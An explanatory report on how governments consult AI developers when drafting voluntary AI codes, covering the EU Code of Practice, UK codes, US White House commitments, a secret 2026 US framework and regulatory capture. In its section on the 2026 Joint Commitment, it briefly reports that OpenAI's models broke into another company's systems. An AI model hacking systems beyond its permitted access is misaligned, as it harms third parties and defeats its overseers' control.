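# How governments consult AI developers when drafting voluntary AI codes

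## What voluntary AI codes are and how governments consult on them

A voluntary code is a written set of practices that a company may adopt or sign without being legally required to. Governments have written several such codes for artificial intelligence since 2023. The most demanding are for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. These codes typically cover how a developer tests a model for dangerous abilities, how it protects the model from theft, and what it tells the authorities and the public. A company that formally agrees to follow a code is called a signatory.

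The UK government published a list of safety practices for frontier AI developers in 2023 and a code on the cyber security of AI in January 2025. The European Union published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. In June 2026, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. In each case, officials had to decide how to consult the companies whose conduct they hoped to change.

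### What signing brings

The word "voluntary" covers quite different arrangements. In the EU, signing gives a company an easier way to comply with the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which places duties on providers of general-purpose models whether or not they sign. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes the code as a voluntary tool for showing that a provider meets those duties. Signatories can expect less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in some other way. When it invited signatures, the European Commission (2025) added that its enforcement against signatories would focus on whether they adhere to the code. The code itself creates no binding obligations, as the law firm Paul, Weiss noted in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*.

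Companies can therefore decline to sign the code, but they must still comply with the Act. The European Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta is not on the list. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright.

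The US framework has no comparable law behind it. The president's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs agencies to design the framework "with AI developers". A developer that takes part can ask the government whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose hacking abilities pass a classified threshold. It can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and it has a say in who those partners are. That part of the order does not authorise compulsory licensing, and the order gives nobody rights they can enforce in court.

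Concern for reputation may partly replace the legal pressure that developers face in Europe. A legal commentary on Mondaq, *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*, suggested that taking part could become close to mandatory in practice, since a developer that stays out risks national-security scrutiny and harm to its reputation. TechTarget (2026) also questioned how voluntary the framework would be for companies that sell to federal agencies. Both articles based their concerns on the terms of the order, and neither cited a company that had refused and suffered for it.

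The UK government asked even less of companies in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). It described nine groups of practices, stated that companies were not required to adopt them, and did not ask companies to sign anything. The government had encouraged developers to publish their own safety policies before its AI Safety Summit that November, and outsiders could compare those policies with the list. The government's later *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) has a wider reach because officials planned to use it in writing a global standard at the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). A company that follows the code early may already be prepared if its customers later demand that it meet the standard.

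### An invented measure

A hypothetical measure makes the ways of consulting easier to compare. Suppose a draft code includes this one: before releasing a model, a developer gives outside testers 20 working days with it.

The invented measure resembles provisions in real texts. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety chapter of the EU code, commits signatories to giving their evaluation teams enough time to design, run and analyse their tests, with "at least 20 business days" as an example of a suitable period for most risks and methods. Signatories must also give independent external evaluators adequate time. The American figure of 30 days is a maximum and applies to the government's own access. The invented measure sets a fixed minimum for outsiders, which makes it simpler to state and probably harder to agree on.

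### Requests for comment

A request for comment is a public invitation to send written answers to a government's questions or written comments on its draft. Officials also call it a request for information or a call for views. Anyone may reply, and developers, trade associations, academics, campaign groups and private citizens all do. The replies are separate documents, often public, which officials must then compare and weigh themselves.

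Contributions vary widely in length. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) gathered 13,698 comments from 40 US federal dockets on AI (a docket is the official file on one proposal or request). They set aside 10,452 as too short to have much substance. Individuals wrote about four fifths of those, so most comments from private citizens were brief.

Early on, officials may not yet know which practices exist or what people disagree about, so they can ask open questions to find out. Later, when they have a full draft, they can ask for objections to particular sentences. The UK government consulted at this later stage in *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, which set out its proposed voluntary code and asked for responses.

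In written comments on the 20-day measure, a testing company might say that some experiments need six weeks, a developer might warn about leaks, and a small firm might ask who pays. Officials would learn the range of positions quickly and cheaply, but they would find it harder to tell which figure was right, because commenters do not have to answer one another.

### Working groups

A working group is a limited set of invited or selected participants who discuss or draft text over several meetings. It may include only officials and developers, or also academics, civil society organisations and companies that build products on other firms' models. It is most useful in the middle of drafting, once there is text to debate, because it produces wording or at least a shorter list of disagreements.

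For the EU code, independent experts led working groups drawn from a larger plenary. The European Commission also announced provider workshops, where a code's drafters meet only with the companies it would apply to. The US order names only federal agencies and AI developers as designers of the framework.

Meetings can reveal that participants are arguing about different things. Developers who object to 20 working days for testing may really be worried about when that period starts. If it starts only when the final version of the model exists, the measure delays every release by four weeks. If testers can begin on a nearly finished version, the delay may be a few days, though the testers will want a promise that the model will not change much afterwards. A written comment can raise this point, but a working group can settle it in an afternoon and draft the wording. However, anyone absent from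 the meeting has no say in what is agreed.

### Feasibility studies

A feasibility study checks whether developers can carry out a proposed measure, what resources they would need and how soon they could do it. It needs engineers from at least one developer, people who would do the outside testing and, preferably, someone independent of both groups to run it. The study gathers evidence on the staff hours, computing costs and days of delay the measure would involve, as well as security problems and ways round them. It is most useful once the measure is specific enough to try but before the text is final.

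Researchers could study the 20-day measure by giving two or three teams of testers access, under secure conditions, to a model that a developer is about to release. They could record what the teams find by the fifth, tenth and twentieth day, and how many of the developer's engineers the testing occupies. The results would apply only to that model and those testers, and a different kind of risk might need a different period, but officials would have better evidence than competing assertions.

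Governments have sometimes published lists of practices without settling whether all of them are feasible. The UK government acknowledged in 2023 that some practices on its list might "ultimately prove technically infeasible or undesirable". The EU code instead includes an exception in its Safety and Security chapter, which lets a signatory proceed without qualified external evaluators if it searches for them early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but fails to appoint any. The signatory must then account for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the model's risks are acceptable. Under a clause like this, the developer is the first to judge feasibility in each case.

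### From first questions to review

A full drafting process usually starts with open questions, moves to a first draft and rounds of discussion and redrafting, and ends with a published text that companies can sign or adopt. Requests for comment suit the opening stage and later drafts, working groups suit the discussions in between, and feasibility studies are useful whenever a particular measure is in doubt. The code is reviewed after publication because testing methods and models change quickly.

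The EU process had most of these stages. The experts who chaired the work on the safety chapter say, on a site run by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, that they had nine months between their appointment and the final text. The code went through three drafts and missed its original deadline of May 2025. After its publication on 10 July, the Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, confirmed that it was an adequate way to show compliance. The Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August. Signatories now meet in a taskforce, chaired by the Commission's AI Office, to help them apply the code consistently.

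The UK's cyber security code went through a call for views, was published, and then went to ETSI, where a standards committee could revise its substance again. The American schedule was much shorter. The president gave agencies 60 days from 2 June 2026 to design the framework, and the White House order does not require a public draft or a comment period.

### Why US law leaves the format to officials

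That omission may surprise some readers, because American agencies normally have to consult the public before they make rules. Section 553 of the 1946 *Administrative Procedure Act*, as reproduced by the National Archives, requires an agency to publish notice of a proposed rule, let interested people submit written data, views or arguments, consider the relevant material, and issue a concise statement of the final rule's basis and purpose. Lawyers call this notice-and-comment procedure.

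The notice-and-comment requirement in section 553 of the US Administrative Procedure Act generally applies to what the Congressional Research Service (2026) calls substantive or legislative rules, which carry the force of law. Section 553 exempts "general statements of policy" and interpretative rules, along with military and foreign affairs functions. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* explains that guidance documents are generally not binding and face fewer procedural requirements. The same is true of a code that companies are free to ignore, so officials may put it out for comment, negotiate it in a closed meeting, or write it alone.

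The line between policy statements and legislative rules is not always clear. In *Rulemaking and the guidance exemption*, Levin calls how to apply it possibly the most frequently litigated question of rulemaking procedure in the federal courts. The Congressional Research Service notes in a separate report that challenges often depend on whether a supposed policy statement is really a legislative rule. If an agency began to penalise developers for ignoring a "voluntary" framework, the developers could argue that it had made a binding rule without the required procedure. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, has recommended that agencies not use policy statements to create standards that bind the public.

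Agencies can also consult when the law does not require it. In its Recommendation 76-5, ACUS observed that many already did so for policy statements, and argued that this increased confidence in the eventual decision and acceptance of it. However, *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that formal rulemaking has become so slow and legally risky that agencies increasingly avoid it and issue less transparent guidance instead. Dickinson is sceptical of technology-specific regulation in general, but this point about procedure does not depend on that view. An official who chooses a voluntary code also avoids the duty to consult the public on it.

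### Why governments ask developers at all

Developers have information that nobody else does, including unpublished test results, records of security incidents, plans for the next model, and experience with safeguards that never appeared in a paper. Tran and colleagues note that AI regulators rely heavily on technical expertise that the regulated firms are often best placed to produce. For the invented measure, only the developer knows how long a finished model normally waits before release and what its staff do in that time.

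Developers also have to carry out the measures. An outside tester may need the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer), a version without the usual safeguards, large amounts of computing power, and engineers who can fix a broken test. The Safety and Security chapter provides for all of these where appropriate, and they must come mostly from the developer. Drafters who have never asked how such access works can easily write a measure that a company could follow exactly while its testers learn very little.

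The meaning of some terms in the EU code depends on what developers do after publication. The code's glossary defines "best practice" as the methods that providers of the most advanced models accept as best for assessing and reducing systemic risks, meaning the large-scale harms specific to such models. "State of the art" goes beyond best practice to include the forefront of research, so providers set only part of that standard.

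Developers can also refuse to sign a voluntary code. The chairs of the EU safety chapter expected it to cover only about 5 to 15 companies, according to the statement on the Future of Life Institute site, so one or two absences would be noticeable. This gives developers bargaining strength. In a meeting, that strength is hard to separate from their expertise, because the same person may say both "We cannot do this in 20 days" and "we will not sign if you ask for 20 days". Officials have good reason to defer to the first statement if it is true, but the second is a condition for signing and gives no evidence of whether the measure is sound.

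### Regulatory capture

The danger here is usually called regulatory capture, in which an industry's own efforts steer the rules that govern it away from the public interest and towards the industry's. The most famous account is *The theory of economic regulation*, a 1971 article by the Chicago economist George Stigler. His central claim was that an industry usually obtains its own regulation from the state, and that the rules are "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he did not use the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, but readers have associated it with him ever since.

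Stigler argued that an industry can use the state's coercive power to obtain subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. Voters seldom stop it, because informing themselves and voting on each question would take too much time and effort. As an illustration, he examined the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits were looser where farms had many trucks, where roads were better, and where railways ran mostly long hauls and so faced less competition from trucks. These factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits on four-wheel trucks.

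The pattern fits Stigler's theory, but it does not show who did what. A later assessment in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses, with the famous sentence as the main example. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object more specifically to Stigler's advice that scholars should deduce a policy's intended effects from its actual effects. Almost any rule benefits somebody, so a researcher who looks for winners will find them, whether or not they played any part in creating the rule.

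Their own test is stricter. To claim capture, a critic should give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn, show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and show that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. They call it "deeply insufficient" to show that an industry benefits from a rule. They accept that this standard will miss some real cases, but think that finding capture where there is none is the more common error at present. Under what they call weak capture, industry influence has made a rule less beneficial, but the public is still better off with it than with no rule. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the rule were scrapped or entirely replaced.

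Both accounts were developed to explain binding regulation. A voluntary code gives industry less coercive state power to use for its own benefit, but it can protect industry from rules it would like less. Carpenter and Moss reproduce an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer and later US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney wrote that the new railway commission would satisfy the popular demand for supervision with supervision that was almost entirely nominal, and would shield the railways from "hasty and crude legislation". A weak AI code could serve the same purpose. However, Carpenter and Moss caution that the letter records what one interested man expected of the commission, and is no evidence that the commission behaved that way.

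Suppose developers object to the invented measure and get what they wanted, so the published code gives testers 10 working days instead of 20. If a trial had shown that testers find nearly everything important in the first 10 days, the public loses little from the change and the charge of capture fails, however hard the companies lobbied. If officials had good evidence that the last 10 days matter, and dropped them because developers who knew this threatened not to sign, the case comes close to meeting all parts of the test for capture. It would probably still be weak capture, since 10 days of outside testing is better than none.

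## The view that developers should negotiate codes directly with government

On this view, a government should negotiate a voluntary code directly with the few developers it would apply to, without a public draft or a wider drafting group. The Trump administration has come closest to working this way. In WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, White House spokesperson Liz Huston described the president's June 2026 order on frontier models as a "commonsense approach of collaborating with industry to balance innovation and security". Officials, executives and analysts have each made parts of the argument, but rarely all of it together.

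### The case for direct talks

The argument for direct negotiation starts from the premise that developers know things about their models that no one else does. Trump made a version of this point in September 2026, when he told reporters that it was very hard for somebody to come in and "get into these models" because they were so complex, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

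Governments have some knowledge of their own. Leading developers already submit models for voluntary testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, as Axios reported in *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Its staff can observe a model's behavior directly, but they still depend on the company to learn its plans and costs.

Developers can share some of what they know only in private. In talks on the invented 20-day measure, a developer could show officials the release date of an unannounced model, or a weakness it has not yet fixed. It would not put either in a public comment, where rivals and attackers could read it. The government also has information it needs to keep private. If it published the exact score at which a model's hacking abilities start to worry officials, a developer could tune a model to score just below that.

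Small groups also work faster. A White House official said that agencies met the June order's 60-day deadline, whereas the EU code took about nine months and still came out late. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 during the 60-day US period, so a slow process risks producing rules for models that developers have already replaced.

Supporters also expect companies to keep promises they helped to write. A developer that agreed the wording of a measure cannot easily complain later that nobody asked whether it was workable, and its staff already know what the measure requires. A chief executive who signs in front of the president has a reputation to protect. Trump called the commitments that six companies signed in September "morally binding", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said developers were "moving together as one".

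These are good reasons for officials to talk to developers, sometimes in private, but weaker reasons to exclude everyone else. The Administrative Conference of the United States used much the same argument about acceptance to support public consultation. A developer's need to protect its secrets also does not explain why the finished code should be secret.

### The White House commitments of 2023

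The Biden administration negotiated the first prominent set of voluntary commitments on frontier AI. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the president and vice president called in the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023. The White House then held a further meeting on cybersecurity at the companies' request. Biden also met outside experts and researchers in San Francisco in June.

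On 21 July the administration announced commitments from seven companies, the original four plus Amazon, Meta and Inflection. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, thought it notable that the commitments explicitly targeted frontier models. The companies promised, among other things, internal and external red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults.

In the text reproduced in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks*, commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies therefore took on no new testing duties for the models they were already selling. They intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

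The talks took less than three months and included most leading American developers. However, the reporters O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. That gap may partly explain why the companies could agree so quickly, since a named auditor with powers is much harder to accept than auditing in principle.

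### How a 90-day window became 30 days

The 2026 order arose partly from concern about Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company called too dangerous to release publicly (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). Officials had a draft by mid-May, which Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* prints in full. Under the draft, a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 90 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", organisations that receive a model early so that they can, for example, strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

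The White House reportedly shared the draft with private-sector representatives late on Tuesday 19 May (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The next evening David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI czar, took industry's concerns to President Trump. Gizmodo, citing Politico, reports that Sacks said companies were already cooperating and that any federal review could slow innovation and give China an edge. He also feared that a voluntary framework would one day become mandatory. On Thursday Trump called off the signing while some of the executives he had invited were still travelling to Washington (Fortune, 2026). He told reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it."

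Accounts differ on who persuaded Trump not to sign the order. SiliconANGLE, citing Politico, lists Sacks, Elon Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, among its opponents, while OpenAI reportedly supported it. *Who killed Trump's AI order*, in The Standard, reports that Musk and Meta both denied having stopped it. Musk wrote that he spoke to Trump only after the president had declined to sign, and Meta said the same of Zuckerberg. Whichever account is right, the industry did not have a single position. A government that negotiates with developers has to choose which ones to listen to, and the most reluctant may have the most influence because the president wants them at the ceremony.

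The 90-day figure is certain because the draft is public. The evidence that tech companies pushed for a 14-day window instead is weaker, as it comes from a report in The Standard that cites The Information and other media.

Companies had several reasons for wanting a shorter window. Industry representatives argued that a long one would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. Axios also reported a concern that a company that had given its model to the US government for 90 days might be unable to share it with allied countries that wanted to run their own safety tests. Officials should want to hear this concern, whoever raises it, because losing the allies' tests would make the measure less useful for security. But the order could have addressed it without shortening the window, by allowing allied testers to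 work on the model during the 90 days.

Executives also helped to revive the order. According to WIRED, leaders at several of the largest AI firms told the administration that it could not delay for ever, because their models were only becoming more powerful. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, worked with the Treasury secretary and the national cyber director to bring the proposal back. Trump approved it on Monday 1 June, once he felt a 30-day window had enough industry support, and signed it the next day. Anthropic called it "an important step".

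In the section on frontier models, the window is the only substantive change between the leaked draft and the order the White House published. Axios reported in *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) that Sacks had secured the 30 days and the framework's voluntary status, and that he and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council had pushed for the clause against mandatory licensing. Both the clause and the voluntary status were already in the May draft, so if they were concessions, officials had made them before Trump called off the first signing.

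The change from 90 days to 30 meets part of Carpenter and Moss's test for regulatory capture. Companies objected to the draft, and the policy moved most of the way towards the figure they reportedly wanted. But the test also requires evidence that a different policy would have served the public better, and neither text gives a reason for its number. If government testers can find a model's dangerous hacking abilities in four weeks, the public lost little, and the agencies could have checked whether four weeks is enough by trying it on a single model.

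### A finished framework that nobody published

The June order left most of the detail to the framework, but it made the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) responsible for deciding, in consultation with other officials, which models count. Agencies could share their classified assessments of models' hacking abilities with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

The talks continued into July. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the two sides were discussing benchmarks, timelines, and who would get access to new models in the United States and abroad.

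Meanwhile, the government was dealing with models one at a time. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in June the government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by placing export controls on them, then worked with the company on their security before allowing them back. The government also worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July. Later that month, Google said it had given the government early access to one of its models.

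Developers therefore had a strong reason to want written terms. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) described some in the industry as yearning for a return to Biden-style regulation. The episode also suggests that companies do not simply dictate terms to a government that depends on them. A developer could refuse to join the framework, but it had just seen officials use other means to remove a competitor's products from sale.

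Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave the administration feedback on a draft before the 1 August deadline. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was complete and said the administration was talking to "many more" companies than those three. Neither the draft nor the final framework is public, so outsiders cannot tell what the three developers asked for or whether officials changed anything in response. Outsiders know about the earlier change from 90 days to 30 only because somebody leaked the May draft.

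The next day the White House met with companies to review the text. Forlini names Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among those present, along with various smaller companies. According to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, the participants agreed to the arrangement and the administration had no plans to publish it.

Some of the contents reached reporters anyway. According to Nolan, the framework covers models that are closed-source, state of the art and a risk to national security, but a person familiar with the briefing said that nobody had clearly defined the last two terms. Officials from several parts of the administration would review submitted models and keep them in high-security environments with detailed access logs. During the review, the company's own employees might have only limited use of the model.

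Developers would also have to submit a model when it was as close to launch-ready as possible. This settles when the review period begins, which the hypothetical 20-day measure did not specify. Reviewers would test something close to the product customers will use, and the developer would accept a delay of up to 30 days just before launch.

The order gives no reason for keeping the framework secret. Axios pointed out that the order classifies the benchmarking process and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework itself. Asked about this, the White House official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The official was claiming a right to withhold the text, but did not say what harm publishing it would do. Forlini wrote that it was unclear whether the motive was national security, a wish to avoid comments from outside experts,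 or something else.

The framework was still unreleased on 6 October 2026, when *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that two Democratic senators had written to ask about industry's influence on it. Outsiders know about its terms only through people who described them to journalists.

### Objections from those outside the room

Smaller developers complained first, along with those that release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders because they would face fewer obstacles. But Nolan found that some of these companies feared the exclusion would hurt them, because customers might prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could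 voluntarily submit a model for review.

Leaving out open-weight models may also weaken the framework as a security measure. US officials are very worried about open-weight releases from Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, which a framework for closed models does not cover. A Chinese developer might have ignored an American voluntary code anyway, but an American open-weight developer in the talks could at least have asked what officials planned to do about those releases.

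Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that campaigns for enforceable federal AI rules, objected to the secrecy itself. "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work," it wrote. In September it and the Center for Democracy and Technology led a letter from more than 25 left- and right-leaning organisations asking the White House to publish the text. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) sets out the coalition's argument that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers while everyone else works without knowing what is in the framework.

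Adam Thierer, of the free-market think tank R Street, feared that officials would have too much power over the companies. He told Nolan that the administration seemed likely to produce "something far more arbitrary and burdensome" than its predecessor had, and called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". He is formally wrong, because the order rules out mandatory licensing. But if nobody has defined "national-security risk", a developer cannot predict whether officials will expect to see its model, and after June it had reason to fear the consequences of guessing wrong. A published definition would protect companies as well as the public.

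The official's remark about "many more" industry partners partly answers the complaint about access, and smaller companies did attend the August meeting. However, Stan cites a Semafor report that the administration generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its preview of the framework. The two accounts may describe different conversations. Either way, the only groups known to have seen the text were companies and government.

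Secrecy is much easier to defend for the parts of the framework that an attacker or a calculating developer could exploit, such as the tests and the threshold, than for the rest. A small developer needs to know how to apply for a review, when the 30 days begin and whether its staff can use the model in the meantime, and a hostile state would learn little from this information. Officials could have published those terms and kept the sensitive parts in a classified annex.

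### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

The next agreement was public. On 29 September 2026, after a meeting with Trump at the White House, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball describes it as a four-point plan. The companies promised to:

- adopt internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended;
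- give internal oversight staff enough authority to keep models from hacking into technical systems;
- have third parties evaluate them; and
- set up an independent committee at board level to review reports on how the controls are working.

The White House announced no way to enforce any of this. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump praised the "tremendous self-policing" he had already seen from developers and said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with people who misused the models.

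Others were more welcoming. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considered the commitment in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, though one that left other questions unanswered. Zuckerberg told reporters that the companies saw it as "a start", not as the only thing they would ever do.

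Later events give that claim some support. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, citing Semafor, reports that in early December the White House's AI task force and the developers agreed deadlines. Developers are to have internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and independent compliance committees by 31 January 2027. The 2023 commitments did not specify who would do the auditing. With the new deadlines, outsiders will at least be able to ask each company, on a known date, whether it has an evaluator and who that is. It is unknown what will happen to a company that misses a deadline.

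The deadlines apply to setting up teams and committees, so a company could meet them all and still have weak safeguards. Duball notes that on the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Company emails seen by the newspaper showed executives calling for faster testing. OpenAI was one of the seven companies that promised internal and external red-teaming in 2023. The report is a reason to doubt that helping to write a promise is enough to make a company keep it when a release is due, though one case does not show that negotiated promises generally fail.

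The administration has considered firmer arrangements. It circulated a draft order that would have created a self-regulatory organisation for companies with state-of-the-art models, meaning an industry body that sets rules for its own members. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that work on the order had stopped. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported at the time of the signing that the White House was considering whether to give the Joint Commitment legal force. Doing so would bind the six companies to terms they had helped to settle for themselves, and might also bind competitors that had no part in the talks.

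### The Dumfries House Principles

In Britain, an outside organisation drafted the most recent agreement, the Dumfries House Principles. King Charles invited AI developers and others to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland in the autumn of 2026, and about two months of negotiation followed. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that holds conferences on relations between Britain and the United States, wrote the text and launched it in December, with signatories including Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft.

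Under the ten principles, as LaCasse summarises them, developers will build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design", keep humans in control of them, and protect the environment. Other principles concern prudence, fairness and human dignity. The King spoke of "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement" during the talks.

Because Ditchley drafted the principles, no developer had to accept a rival's wording, and no government department had to defend them as its own policy. The public can also criticize them, which it cannot do with the American framework. But the principles are far more general than the framework appears to be, and it is unclear whether they bind anyone. A developer can promise to be honest and transparent without changing its release schedule, but it would have to change that schedule if it promised outside testers 20 working days. The talks at Dumfries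 House do not show whether an independent drafter could have persuaded the same companies to make the second promise.

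## The view that independent experts should draft in an open process

At Dumfries House, an outside organisation wrote the text after talks among invited participants. In a more ambitious version, independent experts draft the code, a much wider range of people comment, and the drafts are published along the way. The European Union used this method between July 2024 and July 2025 to produce its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Most of the evidence about the method comes from that one case.

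### The case for a drafter with nothing to sell

Developers have relevant knowledge, but they also have a stake in the outcome because they bear the cost of complying with a code. Other participants have interests too. Companies that sell model testing gain from a rule requiring outside tests, and publishers gain from strict copyright terms. An expert with no money at stake can listen to all of them and decide whose account is most convincing.

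The invented measure gives outside testers 20 working days with a model. Suppose developers tell the drafter in a private meeting that this is too long, because testers might leak the model. The drafter publishes a new version with 15 days and strict security conditions. Testing companies reply that the conditions would rule out half their tools, so the drafter revises the measure again. If officials had negotiated only with developers, the testers would not have seen the conditions until the code was finished.

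Publication also lets outsiders notice that a measure has changed, and ask why, without having to rely on a leak.

The argument depends on the experts being independent, knowing enough to recognise a bad excuse, and having time to read the submissions they receive. Critics of the EU process have questioned all three assumptions.

The EU adopted this method after trying something closer to direct negotiation. In *The AIA Code of Practice*, the lawyers Padova and Thess (2024) write that the Commission agreed its 2016 code on illegal hate speech with Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube. Online platforms, other technology companies and the advertising industry then drew up the first code on disinformation in 2018. According to an opinion article in Euronews (2024), many auditors thought the companies behind the 2018 code were doing too little, too late. The Commission pushed them to do better,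 brought in civil society and "strong-armed" participants into appointing an independent academic as chair. The article describes this experience as the blueprint for the AI code. Padova and Thess view the 2018 code more favourably, citing a study for the Commission that found it had produced positive results.

### What the AI Act requires

The legal basis is Article 56 of the AI Act, which requires the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, to "encourage and facilitate" codes of practice. According to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 56*, the Office "may invite" all providers of general-purpose models, along with national authorities, to help draw up a code. Civil society organisations, industry, academia, independent experts and downstream providers (companies that build products on other firms' models) "may support the process".

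The article does not require independent chairs, a plenary or a public draft. The AI Office and the AI Board must aim to ensure that a code takes due account of the needs and interests of everyone concerned, including people affected by the models. Officials can choose how to do this, so a much more closed procedure would probably have been lawful.

Article 56 also set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code, three months before the Act's duties for providers began to apply. If no adequate code existed by 2 August 2025, the Commission could write common rules itself, so developers who hoped the drafting would fail had to consider what rules might replace the code.

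### From a closed plan to an open call

The Commission originally planned to begin with only providers. In July 2024 a group of members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who had helped to draft the Act, wrote to object. ANSA's *AI office must open to society, academia, businesses* (2024) reports that they feared the plan would let companies "define concrete practices on their own terms". They asked for a process that included civil society, academics and other businesses from the start.

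*The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also reports that the AI Office first leaned towards working in private but changed course after public and political pressure. The EU process was therefore open by political choice, and officials could close the next one without changing the law.

On 30 July 2024 the AI Office launched a consultation open to anyone and a call for people to join the drafting. Ten trade associations complained that the six-week consultation fell in the summer holidays and asked for at least two more weeks (Kroet, 2024, *Tech industry wants more time to reply to AI consultation*). CSIS gives the final deadline as 18 September rather than the original 10 September, so the associations seem to have got about half the extra time they asked for.

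Joining the drafting was harder. The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) gave applicants less than four weeks, until 25 August. Organisations had to be in the Transparency Register, the EU's public list of bodies that try to influence its policies. Providers had to show that they operated in the EU or had taken real steps towards doing so. Civil society groups needed a presence in the EU and had to be representative of the people they spoke for. The AI Office encouraged groups that represented only themselves to work through a larger one. Academics and independent experts could apply from anywhere if they could prove relevant expertise, and they took part as individuals.

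### Choosing the chairs

The AI Office appointed 13 people to lead the work. Five chaired or co-chaired the groups on copyright, transparency, risk assessment, technical safeguards and company governance, and eight served as vice-chairs. Their main task was to summarize what participants said and turn it into successive drafts.

The call for applicants required chairs and vice-chairs to be independent. They could have no financial or other interest that might affect their impartiality, had to declare any direct or indirect interest in the code, and had to commit to acting in the public interest. The work was unpaid, although it took time every week and included some intensive periods between September 2024 and April 2025.

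This test's weakness is that it relied on candidates' own declarations and the AI Office's judgment of them. According to the call, the declarations of successful candidates only "might" become public. Unpaid experts also need income from elsewhere, so readers need to know who employs them and who funds those employers to assess their independence.

The biographies in the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* show that academics and researchers led the groups drafting the code. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and Turing Award winner, chaired the group on technical safeguards. Marietje Schaake, a Stanford fellow and former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on governance. Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna led the work on risk assessment. Nuria Oliver, who directs a research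 foundation in Alicante, and Alexander Peukert, a law professor in Frankfurt, co-chaired the group on transparency and copyright.

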